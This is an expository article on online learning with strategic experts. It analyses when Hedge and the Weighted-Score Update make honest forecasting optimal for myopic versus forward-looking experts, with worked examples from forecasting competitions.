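# Myopic and forward-looking strategic experts in repeated online learning

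## The online learning problem and what experts want from it

Prediction with expert advice is a standard problem in machine learning theory. An algorithm, called the learner, forecasts a long series of events using only the forecasts of a panel of experts, who may be people, polling firms or other programs. The learner starts with no information about which experts are accurate, so it gives each one a weight and shifts weight over time towards those whose forecasts turn out well. Over a long run, algorithms from the 1990s predict almost as accurately as the best expert on the panel.

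Those results treat the experts as sources of data with no interests of their own. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) dropped that assumption. Its motivating example was FiveThirtyEight, an American site that forecast elections by averaging polls. The site gave more weight to pollsters with better records and published its ratings of them. A pollster with a low rating can lose clients. An expert that cares about its weight may do better by reporting something other than what it believes, and the learner then works from distorted forecasts.

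A myopic expert cares only about its weight in the next round. A forward-looking expert also cares about later rounds, or cares only about one later round, so it may accept a slightly smaller weight in the next round for a larger one later. An algorithm can therefore make honesty optimal for myopic experts and still reward forward-looking ones for distorting their reports.

### One round of the game

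There are K experts and T rounds, and each round concerns one event that either happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0). Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, describe a protocol in which round t runs like this:

1. Each expert i holds a private belief $b_{i,t}$, the probability it gives to the event.
2. Each expert sends the learner a report $p_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1, which may or may not equal the belief.
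3. The learner makes its own forecast $\bar p_t$. It either selects one expert at random, taking expert i with probability equal to that expert's weight $\pi_{i,t}$, and repeats the report, or it averages all the reports using the weights.
4. The outcome $r_t$ becomes known.
5. The learner and every expert incur a loss, $\ell(\bar p_t, r_t)$ and $\ell(p_{i,t}, r_t)$, between 0 and 1.
6. The learner computes the weights for round t+1.

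The weights for round t depend only on earlier rounds, so an expert's report in round t cannot change its weight in that round, and any reward for the report, honest or not, comes later. With full information, the learner sees all K reports. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the report of the expert it selected and has to estimate how the others would have done.

The standard rule for step 6 is Hedge. Each expert starts with a raw weight $w_{i,1} = 1$, and after every round the learner shrinks it according to the loss:

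$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\, e^{-\eta\, \ell(p_{i,t},\, r_t)}, \qquad \pi_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t+1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{j,t+1}}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how much one round's result changes the weights. Suppose two experts have total losses of 1 and 2. With $\eta = 0.2$ the better one has a weight of 0.55, and with $\eta = 2$ it has 0.88. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, all the weight shifts to the expert with the lowest total loss. Hedge is also called "Multiplicative Weights", although Freeman and colleagues reserve that name for a related algorithm that multiplies raw weights by $1 - \eta\ell$.

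### Regret against reports, regret against beliefs

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\bar p_t, r_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_{i,t}, r_t)$$

With a suitable step size, Hedge has regret at most of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ for any sequence of outcomes. Its average regret per round therefore tends to zero as $T$ grows, which is what "no-regret" means. For the quadratic loss, a learner that averages the reports has regret of order $\ln K$, which does not grow with $T$.

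All of this concerns losses on reports. Belief regret replaces $p_{i,t}$ with $b_{i,t}$ in the second sum, so that the benchmark becomes what the best expert actually thought. Subtract one definition from the other and the learner's own loss cancels:

$$R_{\text{belief}} - R \;=\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(p_{i,t}, r_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(b_{i,t}, r_t)$$

A regret bound does not limit the loss of the experts' reports. Suppose the loss is quadratic, $(p-r)^2$, and every expert foresees every outcome with certainty but always reports 0.5. The learner then also forecasts 0.5, so the learner and each expert lose 0.25 a round, and regret is zero. Reporting their beliefs would have given the experts zero loss, so belief regret is $0.25T$ after $T$ rounds.

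No expert in that example has a motive for reporting 0.5. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give a case where experts do have a motive to misreport. Their learner uses the absolute loss $|p - r|$ and announces either 0 or 1 each round, whichever has more weight behind it. Under the update rule they study, an expert maximises its expected raw weight by reporting 1 if it thinks the event even slightly more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two experts send opposite extreme reports in every round and the learner always chooses the wrong side, for a total loss of T. Exactly one expert is wrong per round, so the better of the two has a reported loss of at most T/2. The textbook guarantee for this learner, a loss of at most about twice the best expert's, still holds for reported losses. But in each round the expert on the wrong side held a belief very close to one half and reported an extreme,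 while the expert on the right side was certain. A belief near one half loses only about 0.5 and a certain, correct belief loses nothing, so the better expert's true loss is at most about T/4, a quarter of the learner's loss.

Belief regret can also be lower than ordinary regret, when the misreports are closer to the outcomes than the beliefs are, but a learner cannot rely on this. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) point out in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* that if the experts misreport wildly, the learner has no hope of guaranteeing low belief regret. If the algorithm is truthful, meaning that reporting one's belief is an optimal strategy, and the experts follow that strategy, the two regrets are equal. If every report lies within a distance $\gamma$ of the belief, the quadratic loss changes by at most $2\gamma$ a round,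 so the two regrets differ by at most $2\gamma T$.

### Proper losses

The rounding in that example came from the absolute loss. A loss is proper if an expert who wants to keep its expected loss low can do no better than report its belief. The quadratic loss, which meteorologists have used to grade forecasts since the 1950s, has this property. An expert with belief b that reports p expects to lose

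$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

Under the squared loss, an expert who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 plus the square of the difference between its report p and 0.7. The 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no report avoids it. Reporting 0.8 raises the expected loss to 0.22, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. Under the absolute loss, the same expert's expected loss is $0.7 - 0.4p$, which is smallest at p = 1, so it reports 1 instead of 0.7.

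Under squared loss, a misreport of 0.1 raises the expert's expected loss by 0.01, but a misreport of 0.01 raises it by only 0.0001. Any other advantage that grows in direct proportion to the misreport, however slight, will therefore outweigh this penalty when the misreport is small enough. A proper loss makes exact honesty optimal only if the expected loss is all the expert cares about.

These experts care about weight, which introduces two complications. Under Hedge, an expert's raw weight depends exponentially on its loss, and its final weight also depends on the other experts' losses, because the learner divides by the total. Roughgarden and Schrijvers avoid the division by assuming that experts want a high raw weight. In their model, honesty is already optimal under the quadratic loss if the learner multiplies raw weights by $1 - \eta\ell$. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling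 every expert's raw weight would change nobody's influence, so a sensible expert cares about its share of the total. Most later work follows them, and "weight" here means that share.

### Four objectives and one formula

What an expert wants, then, is weight in some future round or rounds. The content of the learner's forecast is of no interest to it; an expert who would profit from the forecast being high poses a different problem. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, cover the possibilities with one expression. In round t, expert i chooses its reports to maximise the expected value of

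$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c_{i,t}^{\,s}\; \pi_{i,s}$$

where the coefficients $c_{i,t}^{\,s}$ are non-negative and at least one is positive. Each coefficient is the value the expert, standing in round t, puts on weight in round s. The sum runs to T+1 because the learner makes one more selection after the last event. Without it, an expert would have nothing to gain or lose in round T. Four choices of coefficients cover most of the literature:

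| What the expert wants | Coefficient on round s, seen from round t | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the next round | 1 if s = t+1, otherwise 0 | A pollster who thinks only of the next ratings update |
| Weight summed over all later rounds | 1 for every s after t | An expert who earns a fixed fee each time the learner selects it |
| A discounted sum | $\delta^{\,s-t}$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1 | The same expert, if it prefers its fees sooner |
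| Selection after the last round | 1 if s = T+1, otherwise 0 | A contestant for a single prize |

Because the coefficients can change with t, the formula also covers experts whose plans are inconsistent over time, such as the myopic expert. In round 1 it puts no value on its weight in round 3, but in round 2 it values only that weight. Frongillo and colleagues also classify discounted sums as inconsistent, since their test for consistency requires identical coefficients in every round. That seems too strict, because a discounting expert who moves from round t to round t+1 divides every remaining coefficient by the same $\delta$, which leaves its ranking of plans unchanged.

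An expert needs beliefs about later rounds to form expectations about them, and most of the literature makes two assumptions about these beliefs. The first is that experts fix their beliefs before the first round and do not revise them in response to others' reports. The second is belief independence, introduced in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), under which an expert treats the outcome and its rivals' reports in one round as independent of those in every other round. Within a round, an expert may still think that a rival knows better. The second assumption fails if rivals react to one another's past reports.

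An infinite variety of objectives fits the formula, and a designer cannot check them one at a time. Fortunately it is enough to check the experts who aim at a single target round. Fix the rivals' reports, and write $V_s(\sigma)$ for the weight that expert i expects in round s if it follows a reporting plan $\sigma$ from round t onwards. Let h be the honest plan. Suppose the algorithm is truthful for every single target, so that $V_s(h) \ge V_s(\sigma)$ for every later round s and every plan $\sigma$. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative number preserves it, and so does adding the inequalities up:

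$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c_{i,t}^{\,s}\, V_s(h) \;\ge\; \sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c_{i,t}^{\,s}\, V_s(\sigma)$$

The expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, so the two sides are what the expert expects to get from honesty and from the alternative. Honesty is therefore at least as good as the alternative for every mixture. This step works because the same plan is best for every target. If the best plan for round 5 differed from the best plan for round 9, an expert who cared about both would have to compromise, and the inequalities would not all favor the same plan. If, in addition, a misreport in the current round strictly lowers the expected weight at every later target, it strictly lowers the expected mixture too, because at least one coefficient is positive.

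The converse holds because a single target is a mixture with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest 0. Komiyama and colleagues therefore treat truthfulness for all single-target experts as necessary and sufficient, and Freeman and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of truthfulness for forward-looking experts. Truthfulness for myopic experts gives only the inequality for s = t+1.

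The argument applies only when the coefficients are non-negative and the expert's satisfaction rises in proportion to its weight. It does not cover an expert who earns a bonus only if it is selected in at least half the rounds.

### Playing for a single prize

Most real forecasters would recognise the goal of being selected after the last round. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by the American intelligence community, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid conference travel. Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, ranks entries on a leaderboard and rewards the top few. The usual selection rule picks whoever has the highest total score, as Hedge does with an infinite step size.

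Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters and one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the event happens, the quadratic losses are 0.25 for Alice, 0.01 for Bob and 0.81 for Charlie, so Bob wins. If it does not, Bob's and Charlie's losses swap and Charlie wins. Alice cannot win, even though her forecast is the best possible. If she reports 1 instead, she beats Bob whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises from 0 to 0.5. But her expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, which is worse than the 0.41 expected for Bob and for Charlie.

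Whether misreporting helps Alice depends on how strongly the rule reacts to a single result. In the same contest under Hedge with a step size of 1, she has a 35% chance of selection if she reports honestly and a 31% chance if she reports 1.

Lengthening a forecasting contest does not by itself make honest reporting the best strategy when the highest score wins. The statistician David Aldous wrote in 2019 that honesty is best in the long run, and many organisers have assumed the same, but *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves otherwise with a counterexample. One forecaster knows that each event will go a particular way with probability 0.9, while her rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. Under quadratic loss, she wins if the share of events that go her way exceeds the midpoint between her report and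 theirs. She therefore needs more than 70% if she reports 0.9, but more than 60% if she reports 0.7. Reporting 0.7 lowers her expected accuracy but makes her more likely to win. With 32 or more events, it is strictly better for her than any strategy that stays close to 0.9, as long as her rivals stay close to 0.5. Weak forecasters have the opposite incentive and exaggerate, because they need a lucky streak to win. The paper also shows that two contestants stay roughly truthful if each thinks it can win and neither is too sure what the other will report, which is more likely in a contest of moderate length.

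The best-documented example of someone acting on these incentives is Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. Entrants gave a probability for every possible pairing of the 68 teams and could submit two sets of forecasts. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. In an interview with Kaggle afterwards, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said he had built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five.

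A blog post, *wisdom of week 20* (2017), preserves more of the interview, including the numbers. Landgraf simulated the tournament and his rivals' entries 10,000 times and kept the pair of submissions that reached the top five most often. He estimated that this pair gave him a 25% chance of a prize, compared with 15% if he had submitted his honest average forecast. Some of that gain must come from having two different entries, so the figures do not isolate the benefit of misreporting. Frongillo and colleagues write that he "admitted to skewing" his true predictions, but he was explaining his method, and nothing in the interview suggests he thought it improper.

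The contest also covered only 67 games, the number in a knockout tournament among 68 teams, although Frongillo and colleagues count it as the equivalent of 2,278 events, one for each possible pairing. With so few results to separate several hundred entrants, luck has a large effect on who wins, and a forecaster who plans for luck has an edge over one who ignores it.

Witkowski and colleagues see two problems with this for an organiser who wants accurate forecasts. The winning forecasts are no longer the forecaster's best estimates, and the forecaster spends time modelling the other entrants that could have gone into modelling basketball. The highest-score rule is still the norm. Theorists have proposed alternatives that choose the winner partly at random, but Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no important competition that had used one. They attribute this partly to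 organisers' dislike of drawing lots.

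## Truthfulness for one round and how it fails over several

Algorithms that shift weight gradually give experts less opportunity to misreport strategically than the highest-score contest does. If experts cared only about their raw weights, a simple rule would make honesty optimal over any number of rounds. Honesty is harder to ensure when experts care about their share of the total weight. One algorithm makes honesty optimal for such experts if they look only one round ahead, but honesty can stop being optimal in a game of just two rounds.

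### Experts who want raw weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers study learners that multiply an expert's raw weight after each round by a factor $f(p, r)$, which depends only on that expert's report and the outcome. They prove that such a learner is truthful if and only if the factor is a proper scoring rule, the mirror image of a proper loss in which higher values are better. Under the quadratic loss, the factor $1 - \eta(p-r)^2$ qualifies. An expert with belief b expects it to equal

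$$1 - \eta\, b(1-b) - \eta\,(p-b)^2$$

which is largest at p = b for any step size.

Their proof looks one round ahead, but the extension to a later target round is short. If the expert regards the rounds as independent, its expected raw weight in round s is today's raw weight times a product of such terms, one for each round in between:

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{i,s}] = w_{i,t} \prod_{u=t}^{s-1} \left[\, 1 - \eta\, b_{i,u}(1-b_{i,u}) - \eta\,(p_{i,u}-b_{i,u})^2 \right]$$

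Every term is positive, and each report appears in only one of them, so the expert maximises the product by maximising each term separately. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a belief of 0.7, an honest report multiplies the expected raw weight by 0.958 and a report of 0.8 multiplies it by 0.956, however many rounds away the target is. The rivals' reports do not appear in the formula, so an expert gains nothing by predicting them. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that experts cannot gain by colluding for the next round either, since a group's total expected raw weight is highest when every member is honest.

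This result depends on the independence assumption. Suppose one event settles two rounds, $\eta$ is 0.5, and an expert with belief 0.7 has committed to reporting 0.7 in the second round. That second report will multiply its raw weight by 0.955 if the event happens and by 0.755 if it does not. The expert therefore has more weight at stake if the event happens, so its best report for the first round rises to about 0.747.

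*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) notes in a footnote that Hedge is not truthful even in this easy setting. Hedge multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, which is convex in the loss $\ell$, so of two experts with the same average loss, the one with more variable losses has the higher expected raw weight. With $\eta = 0.5$, an expert who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.75.

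So far the learner has graded experts by the same quadratic loss that it wants to keep low itself. The two can come apart. FiveThirtyEight, for instance, rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss, which is not proper. A learner that cares about absolute loss can still grade its experts with a proper rule, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers do this with the spherical score, which multiplies the raw weight by

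$$1 - \eta\left(1 - \frac{1 - |p-r|}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}\right)$$

The experts are then honest, and a learner that announces 0 or 1 each round loses at most about $2 + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.41$ times as much as the best expert's beliefs would. The factor is 4 when the experts round their reports and 2 when they are assumed to be honest.

No truthful learner of this type can get back to a ratio of 2. The proof uses three experts and an outcome that is always the opposite of the learner's announcement. For most of the game, Ann reports 0.5, Ben reports 0 and Cat reports 1. Ben and Cat are each wrong half the time, so all three have the same total absolute loss. But a strictly proper rule must give Ann more weight than Ben or Cat, since an expert who believes 0.5 has to prefer reporting 0.5 to reporting 0 or 1. In the last stretch Ann reports 1, Ben reports 0 and the event never happens. Ann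 still has more weight than Ben, so the learner is wrong in every round of the game, while Ben is wrong in fewer than half. For the spherical score the last stretch can be an eleventh of the game, which gives a ratio of 2.2. Roughgarden and Schrijvers extend the argument to untruthful algorithms under mild conditions, and to learners that randomise. They conclude that under absolute loss no natural algorithm has vanishing regret against selfish experts. Their best truthful randomised algorithm has at most 2.62 times the best expert's loss.

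With the quadratic loss the learner's goal and the experts' grades agree, and the only remaining difficulty is the division by the total.

### Dividing by the total

Statisticians noticed this difficulty before online learning became a field. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) considered experts whose weights a decision maker updates after seeing the outcome. They observed that an expert who wants a high updated weight will not necessarily report its honest forecast.

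In an example from Freeman and colleagues, expert 1 believes an event has probability 0.5, and all its rivals report 0. Every raw weight starts at 1, and the learner multiplies each by $1 - \eta\ell$, the rule that is truthful for raw weights. With ten experts and $\eta = 0.2$, if expert 1 is honest, its loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so its raw weight ends at 0.95. If the event happens, each of the nine rivals has a loss of 1 and its weight falls to 0.8, so the total is 8.15 and expert 1's share is 11.7%. If the event does not happen, the rivals have no loss, so the total is 9.95 and expert 1's share is 9.5%.

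A given amount of raw weight gives an expert a larger share when the total is small, and here the total is small when the event happens. Expert 1 therefore gains by reporting above 0.5, which gives it slightly more raw weight if the event happens and slightly less if it doesn't. Its best report is 0.543, which raises its expected share from 0.10602 to 0.10606. This tiny gain is enough to make the algorithm untruthful, and Freeman and colleagues show that the incentive to misreport exists whenever there are at least three experts and the game is longer than about ten rounds.

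Other standard algorithms fail too, including gradient descent, which Freeman and colleagues also examine. It adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the loss of the weighted average forecast. An expert with a tenth of the weight and a belief of 0.6 gains by reporting 0.61 when its rivals report 0. For small step sizes its best report is 1, because the algorithm rewards an expert for pulling the average towards the outcome, largely regardless of whether the expert's own forecast was accurate.

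Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, give a general way to restore truthfulness. If an expert's next weight falls linearly in its own loss, with a slope that does not depend on the outcome, then maximising the expected weight is the same as minimising the expected loss, so a proper loss makes honest reporting optimal. The update must also keep the weights summing to one without dividing by their total.

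### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues found such an update in a betting scheme that Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed in 2008. In a wagering mechanism, each player reports a probability and stakes money on it, and after the event the mechanism redistributes the stakes according to accuracy. In Lambert's version, players whose loss is below the stake-weighted average make a profit, those whose loss is above it pay, and the total amount of money stays the same. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) adapts the scheme to combine forecasts from large language models.

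To turn the scheme into a learning algorithm, treat weight as money. Each expert stakes its weight, and what it gets back is its weight for the next round. Staking everything would be too violent. An expert with weight 0.1 and a loss of 1, in a round where nobody else lost anything, would drop to 0.01 at once and could take a long time to recover. Freeman and colleagues therefore let experts stake only a fraction $\eta$ of their weight, at most one half. The result is the Weighted-Score Update:

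$$\pi_{i,t+1} = \pi_{i,t}\left[\,1 - \eta\left(\ell_{i,t} - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}\right)\right]$$

The sum is the experts' weighted average loss. With two experts at weight 0.5, losses of 0.09 and 0.36 and $\eta = 0.5$, the average loss is 0.225 and the new weights are 0.53375 and 0.46625. The new weights always sum to one because the experts' weighted deviations from the average loss cancel. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), this removes the normalizing division, which could otherwise distort the experts' incentives.

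Truthfulness for one round follows by collecting the terms that involve expert i's own loss, which also enters the average:

$$\pi_{i,t+1} = \pi_{i,t}\left[\,1 - \eta\,(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\ell_{i,t} + \eta \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}\right]$$

The last sum depends on the outcome and on the rivals' reports, but expert i cannot change it. The coefficient on $\ell_{i,t}$ is negative, known to the expert before it reports, and the same for both outcomes. The expert therefore wants to minimize its expected loss, and under a proper loss it does so by reporting its belief, whatever its rivals do. With the quadratic loss, a misreport of size d lowers its expected next weight by exactly $\eta\,\pi_{i,t}(1-\pi_{i,t})\,d^2$.

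The regret bound comes from following the weight of the best expert, which starts at 1/K and can never exceed 1. Write $L_t$ for that expert's loss in round t minus the panel's weighted average. Its final weight is

$$\frac{1}{K}\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - \eta L_t) \le 1$$

Take logarithms and use the inequality $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$, which holds for x up to one half. This gives

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta T$$

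The left side is the regret. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K / T}$ balances the two terms and gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$. For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the step size is 0.048 and the bound is 96, or about 0.1 per round. Because myopic experts are honest under this rule, the same bound holds for belief regret. A learner that does not know $T$ can restart with a longer assumed horizon each time the old one runs out, which makes the bound about 3.4 times as large.

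Freeman and colleagues tested the Weighted-Score Update on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest about American football games. Of the 15,702 people who entered in the 2018–19 season, 302 gave a probability for all 267 games, and the test used random panels of these people. The update had almost the same regret as the version of Multiplicative Weights that uses $1-\eta\ell$, while Hedge did better than both because it can exploit the shape of the quadratic loss. Every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison does not measure any harm from misreporting under the untruthful algorithms.

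Mortazavi and colleagues observe that if the next weights depend only on the current weights, the reports and the outcome, then every truthful update is a wagering mechanism that keeps the total weight fixed and never pays out a negative amount. This leaves little room to design a different kind of update. They also note that when all experts share one step size, the Weighted-Score Update is the same as ML-Prod, which Gaillard and colleagues published in 2014 without considering incentives.

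Under bandit feedback, Freeman and colleagues estimate each loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of selecting that expert. They also give every expert a small fixed chance of selection, which limits how large the estimates can get. The algorithm remains truthful for myopic experts, but its regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$, and with ten experts the bound exceeds the largest possible total loss until $T$ reaches about 2,950. Mortazavi and colleagues prove that a tighter analysis cannot improve this growth rate, because for any choice of the algorithm's parameters and a long enough game, some sequence of losses produces regret of that order.

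### Two rounds are enough to break it

The guarantee covers only an expert's weight in the next round, as Freeman and colleagues prove with a small example. Two experts start with equal weight, and expert 1 wants the highest possible weight after two events. It believes the first has probability 0.7 and the second 0.6. Expert 2 reports 0.4 and then 0.

With two experts, the Weighted-Score Update simplifies. If expert 1 has weight w, and D is the rival's loss minus its own, its new weight is

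$$w' = w + \eta\, w(1-w)\, D$$

Under the quadratic loss, an expert with belief b that reports p against a rival's q expects D to equal $(b-q)^2 - (p-b)^2$. No round follows the second, so expert 1 reports its true belief there and expects D to equal $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Its weight then grows by $0.36\,\eta\,w(1-w)$ in expectation, where w is its weight after the first round.

The factor $w(1-w)$ is largest at w = 0.5 and falls away on both sides. If the weight after the first round has mean m and variance v, the expected value of $w(1-w)$ is $m(1-m) - v$. Expert 1's expected final weight is therefore

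$$m + 0.36\,\eta\,\big[\,m(1-m) - v\,\big]$$

Honest reporting maximises m, as in the one-round result, but the variance of D also matters, and it depends on expert 1's report. The variance is $4b(1-b)(p-q)^2$, so any step from 0.7 towards the rival's report of 0.4 reduces it. At 0.4, the two losses would be equal and expert 1's weight could not change. A small step of size d lowers the mean in proportion to $d^2$ and the variance in proportion to d, so for small enough d the benefit of lower variance outweighs the loss in the mean.

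The numbers for $\eta = 0.5$ show how small the stakes are:

| Expert 1's weight | Reports 0.7 (honest) | Reports 0.6944 (best) |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1, if the event happens | 0.53375 | 0.53333 |
| After round 1, if it does not | 0.45875 | 0.45973 |
| Expected after round 1 | 0.511250 | 0.511246 |
| Expected after round 2 | 0.556015 | 0.556019 |

The best misreport lowers the expert's weight by about 4 millionths in the first round and raises it by about 8 millionths in the second, for a net gain of about 4 millionths.

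For a general step size $\eta$, the honest expert's final weight is $0.5 + 0.1125\,\eta - 0.00188\,\eta^3$. Freeman and colleagues print this expression with $\eta^2$ in place of $\eta^3$. They compare honesty with a report of 0.699, for which they give a linear coefficient of 0.112499944. They conclude that the misreport leads to a higher final weight for every step size above 0.0703. The update rule gives a coefficient of 0.11249975, which raises this threshold to 0.149. These slips do not affect the theorem, because at any positive step size, a report below 0.7 but close enough to it leads to a higher final weight than honesty.

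### Which way experts shade, and by how much

The example uses particular beliefs and a particular starting point. Two approximate formulas, one for the Weighted-Score Update and one for Hedge, cover a wider range of cases. They are derived below from the update rules and do not come from the published papers.

It assumes the quadratic loss and a small step size. All the rivals send the same report in each round, called q in the current round, so they gain and lose together and act like a single opponent. The expert has weight w in the current round and cares about its weight in one target round. It regards the rounds as independent and will be honest in the rounds that follow. Luck in those later rounds must also have little effect on its final weight, which holds if the number of rounds is much smaller than $1/(\eta^2 v)$, where v is now the variance of D in a typical round.

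Under the Weighted-Score Update, let G(x) be the weight that the expert can expect in the target round if its weight after the current round is x. When steps are small, the later rounds multiply its odds, $x/(1-x)$, by a factor F that hardly depends on x, so

$$G(x) = \frac{F x}{1 - x + F x}$$

The expert chooses p to maximise the expected value of $G(w')$. Expanding G to second order around w brings in the mean and variance of D, both of which are known exactly from the two-round example. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

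$$p - b \approx 2\eta\, b(1-b)(b-q)\;\frac{w(1-w)\,G''(w)}{G'(w)}$$

For this G, the fraction equals $2(w - V)$, where $V = G(w)$ is the weight the expert expects in the target round, leaving out its expected gain from the current one. Therefore

$$p - b \;\approx\; 4\eta\, b(1-b)(b-q)(w - V) \qquad \text{(Weighted-Score Update)}$$

Hedge is simpler, because each round adds exactly $\eta D$ to the logarithm of the expert's odds. The final weight is an S-shaped function of the total, with slope $V(1-V)$ and curvature $V(1-V)(1-2V)$, and the same steps lead to

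$$p - b \;\approx\; 2\eta\, b(1-b)(b-q)(1 - 2V) \qquad \text{(Hedge)}$$

Both published examples agree with these formulas. In the two-round example, w is 0.5 and V is $0.5 + 0.09\,\eta$, so the Weighted-Score formula gives a shift of $-0.0227\,\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.5$ the report is then 0.6943, against the exact 0.6944. By the same formula, a report of 0.699 starts to beat the truthful one at a step size of about 0.148, against the exact 0.149. In the ten-expert example, b is 0.5, q is 0 and V is about 0.1, so the Hedge formula gives 0.54, against the exact 0.543. That example used the factor $1-\eta\ell$ instead of Hedge's exponential, but the two rules have the same best report to first order in $\eta$ when the belief is 0.5.

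Frongillo and colleagues provide another check on the Hedge formula. They derive the exact best report for an expert who already knows everything about the other rounds. For Hedge it satisfies

$$p = \frac{b\,W_1(1-W_1)}{b\,W_1(1-W_1) + (1-b)\,W_0(1-W_0)}$$

where $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the expert's final weights if the current event does or does not happen. Expanding this for small $\eta$ gives the same formula. It also explains the incentive. A slightly better score moves the final weight most when that weight is near one half, so the expert tilts its report towards the outcome that would leave the contest closer.

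The Weighted-Score shift equals the Hedge shift for the target round minus the Hedge shift for an expert who cares only about the next round, for whom V is roughly w. The Weighted-Score Update cancels the distortion that Hedge creates over one round, leaving only the shift caused by the change in weight that the expert expects between now and the target round. If the target is the next round, V equals w and the remaining shift is zero, as the truthfulness proof requires.

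The table gives the best reports for an expert with belief 0.7 whose rivals report 0.4, with $\eta = 0.05$:

| Weight today | Expected weight in the target round | Best report, Weighted-Score Update | Best report, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.695 |

Under the Weighted-Score Update, an expert who expects to gain weight moves its report towards its rivals' reports, because it expects later results to raise its weight anyway and has more to lose from an unlucky start than to gain from a lucky one. Experts who trust their own beliefs always expect to gain weight or keep the same weight, since the expected D of an honest expert is $(b-q)^2$, which is never negative. The distortion in this setting therefore always makes the forecasts the learner sees more alike than the beliefs behind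 them.

Under Hedge, an expert that expects a final weight below one half exaggerates its disagreement with its rivals, because a lucky result would help it more than an unlucky one would hurt. An expert that expects a final weight above one half plays safe by moving its report towards theirs. On a large panel, nearly every expert starts far below one half, so those who look only a few rounds ahead will mostly exaggerate. The highest-score contest produces a stronger form of this behaviour, in which weak forecasters gamble and strong ones play safe.

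The product $b(1-b)\,|b-q|$ is at most 4/27, so by these formulas the shift is at most about $0.3\,\eta$ under Hedge and $0.6\,\eta$ under the Weighted-Score Update. The expert gains even less from misreporting in one round, roughly $\eta\,V(1-V)(p-b)^2$, which is proportional to $\eta^3$ for shifts of this size. An expert who had to pay even a little for information about its rivals' reports might therefore not bother.

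### What is still open for the Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues noticed how little their expert gained, and left open whether forward-looking experts can ever gain much by misreporting under the Weighted-Score Update, or whether the gain has a small upper bound in every case. No answer seems to have appeared by December 2026. Frongillo and colleagues proved in 2021 that under Hedge, at any horizon, every report further than $4\eta$ from the belief is strictly dominated, but their proof does not cover the Weighted-Score Update. Komiyama and colleagues, who in 2025 found an exactly truthful algorithm for forward-looking experts, still describe the belief-regret bounds of Freeman and colleagues as limited to myopic experts.

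The formula above suggests that misreports are small, of the order of the step size, but it assumes that all rivals report the same thing. When rivals' reports differ, an expert can slightly change their weights relative to each other under the Weighted-Score Update, but not under Hedge. Under Hedge, the ratio of two rivals' weights depends only on their own scores, whereas under the Weighted-Score Update each rival's new weight also depends on the panel's average loss, which includes the expert's own. The effect in a single round is of order $\eta^2$, and nobody has published a bound on what it could add up to over a long game.

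To bound belief regret, a learner needs a limit on the misreports themselves, since belief regret depends on how far the reports are from the beliefs. A bound on the reward would not be enough, because an expert whose chance of selection in the target round is close to zero has almost nothing to gain from any report, and so almost nothing to lose by reporting something far from its beliefs.

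## Algorithms that limit misreporting over any horizon

Frongillo and colleagues proved that the existing Hedge algorithm, with a suitable step size, limits misreports whichever future rounds the experts value. Nobody has proved such a limit for the Weighted-Score Update.

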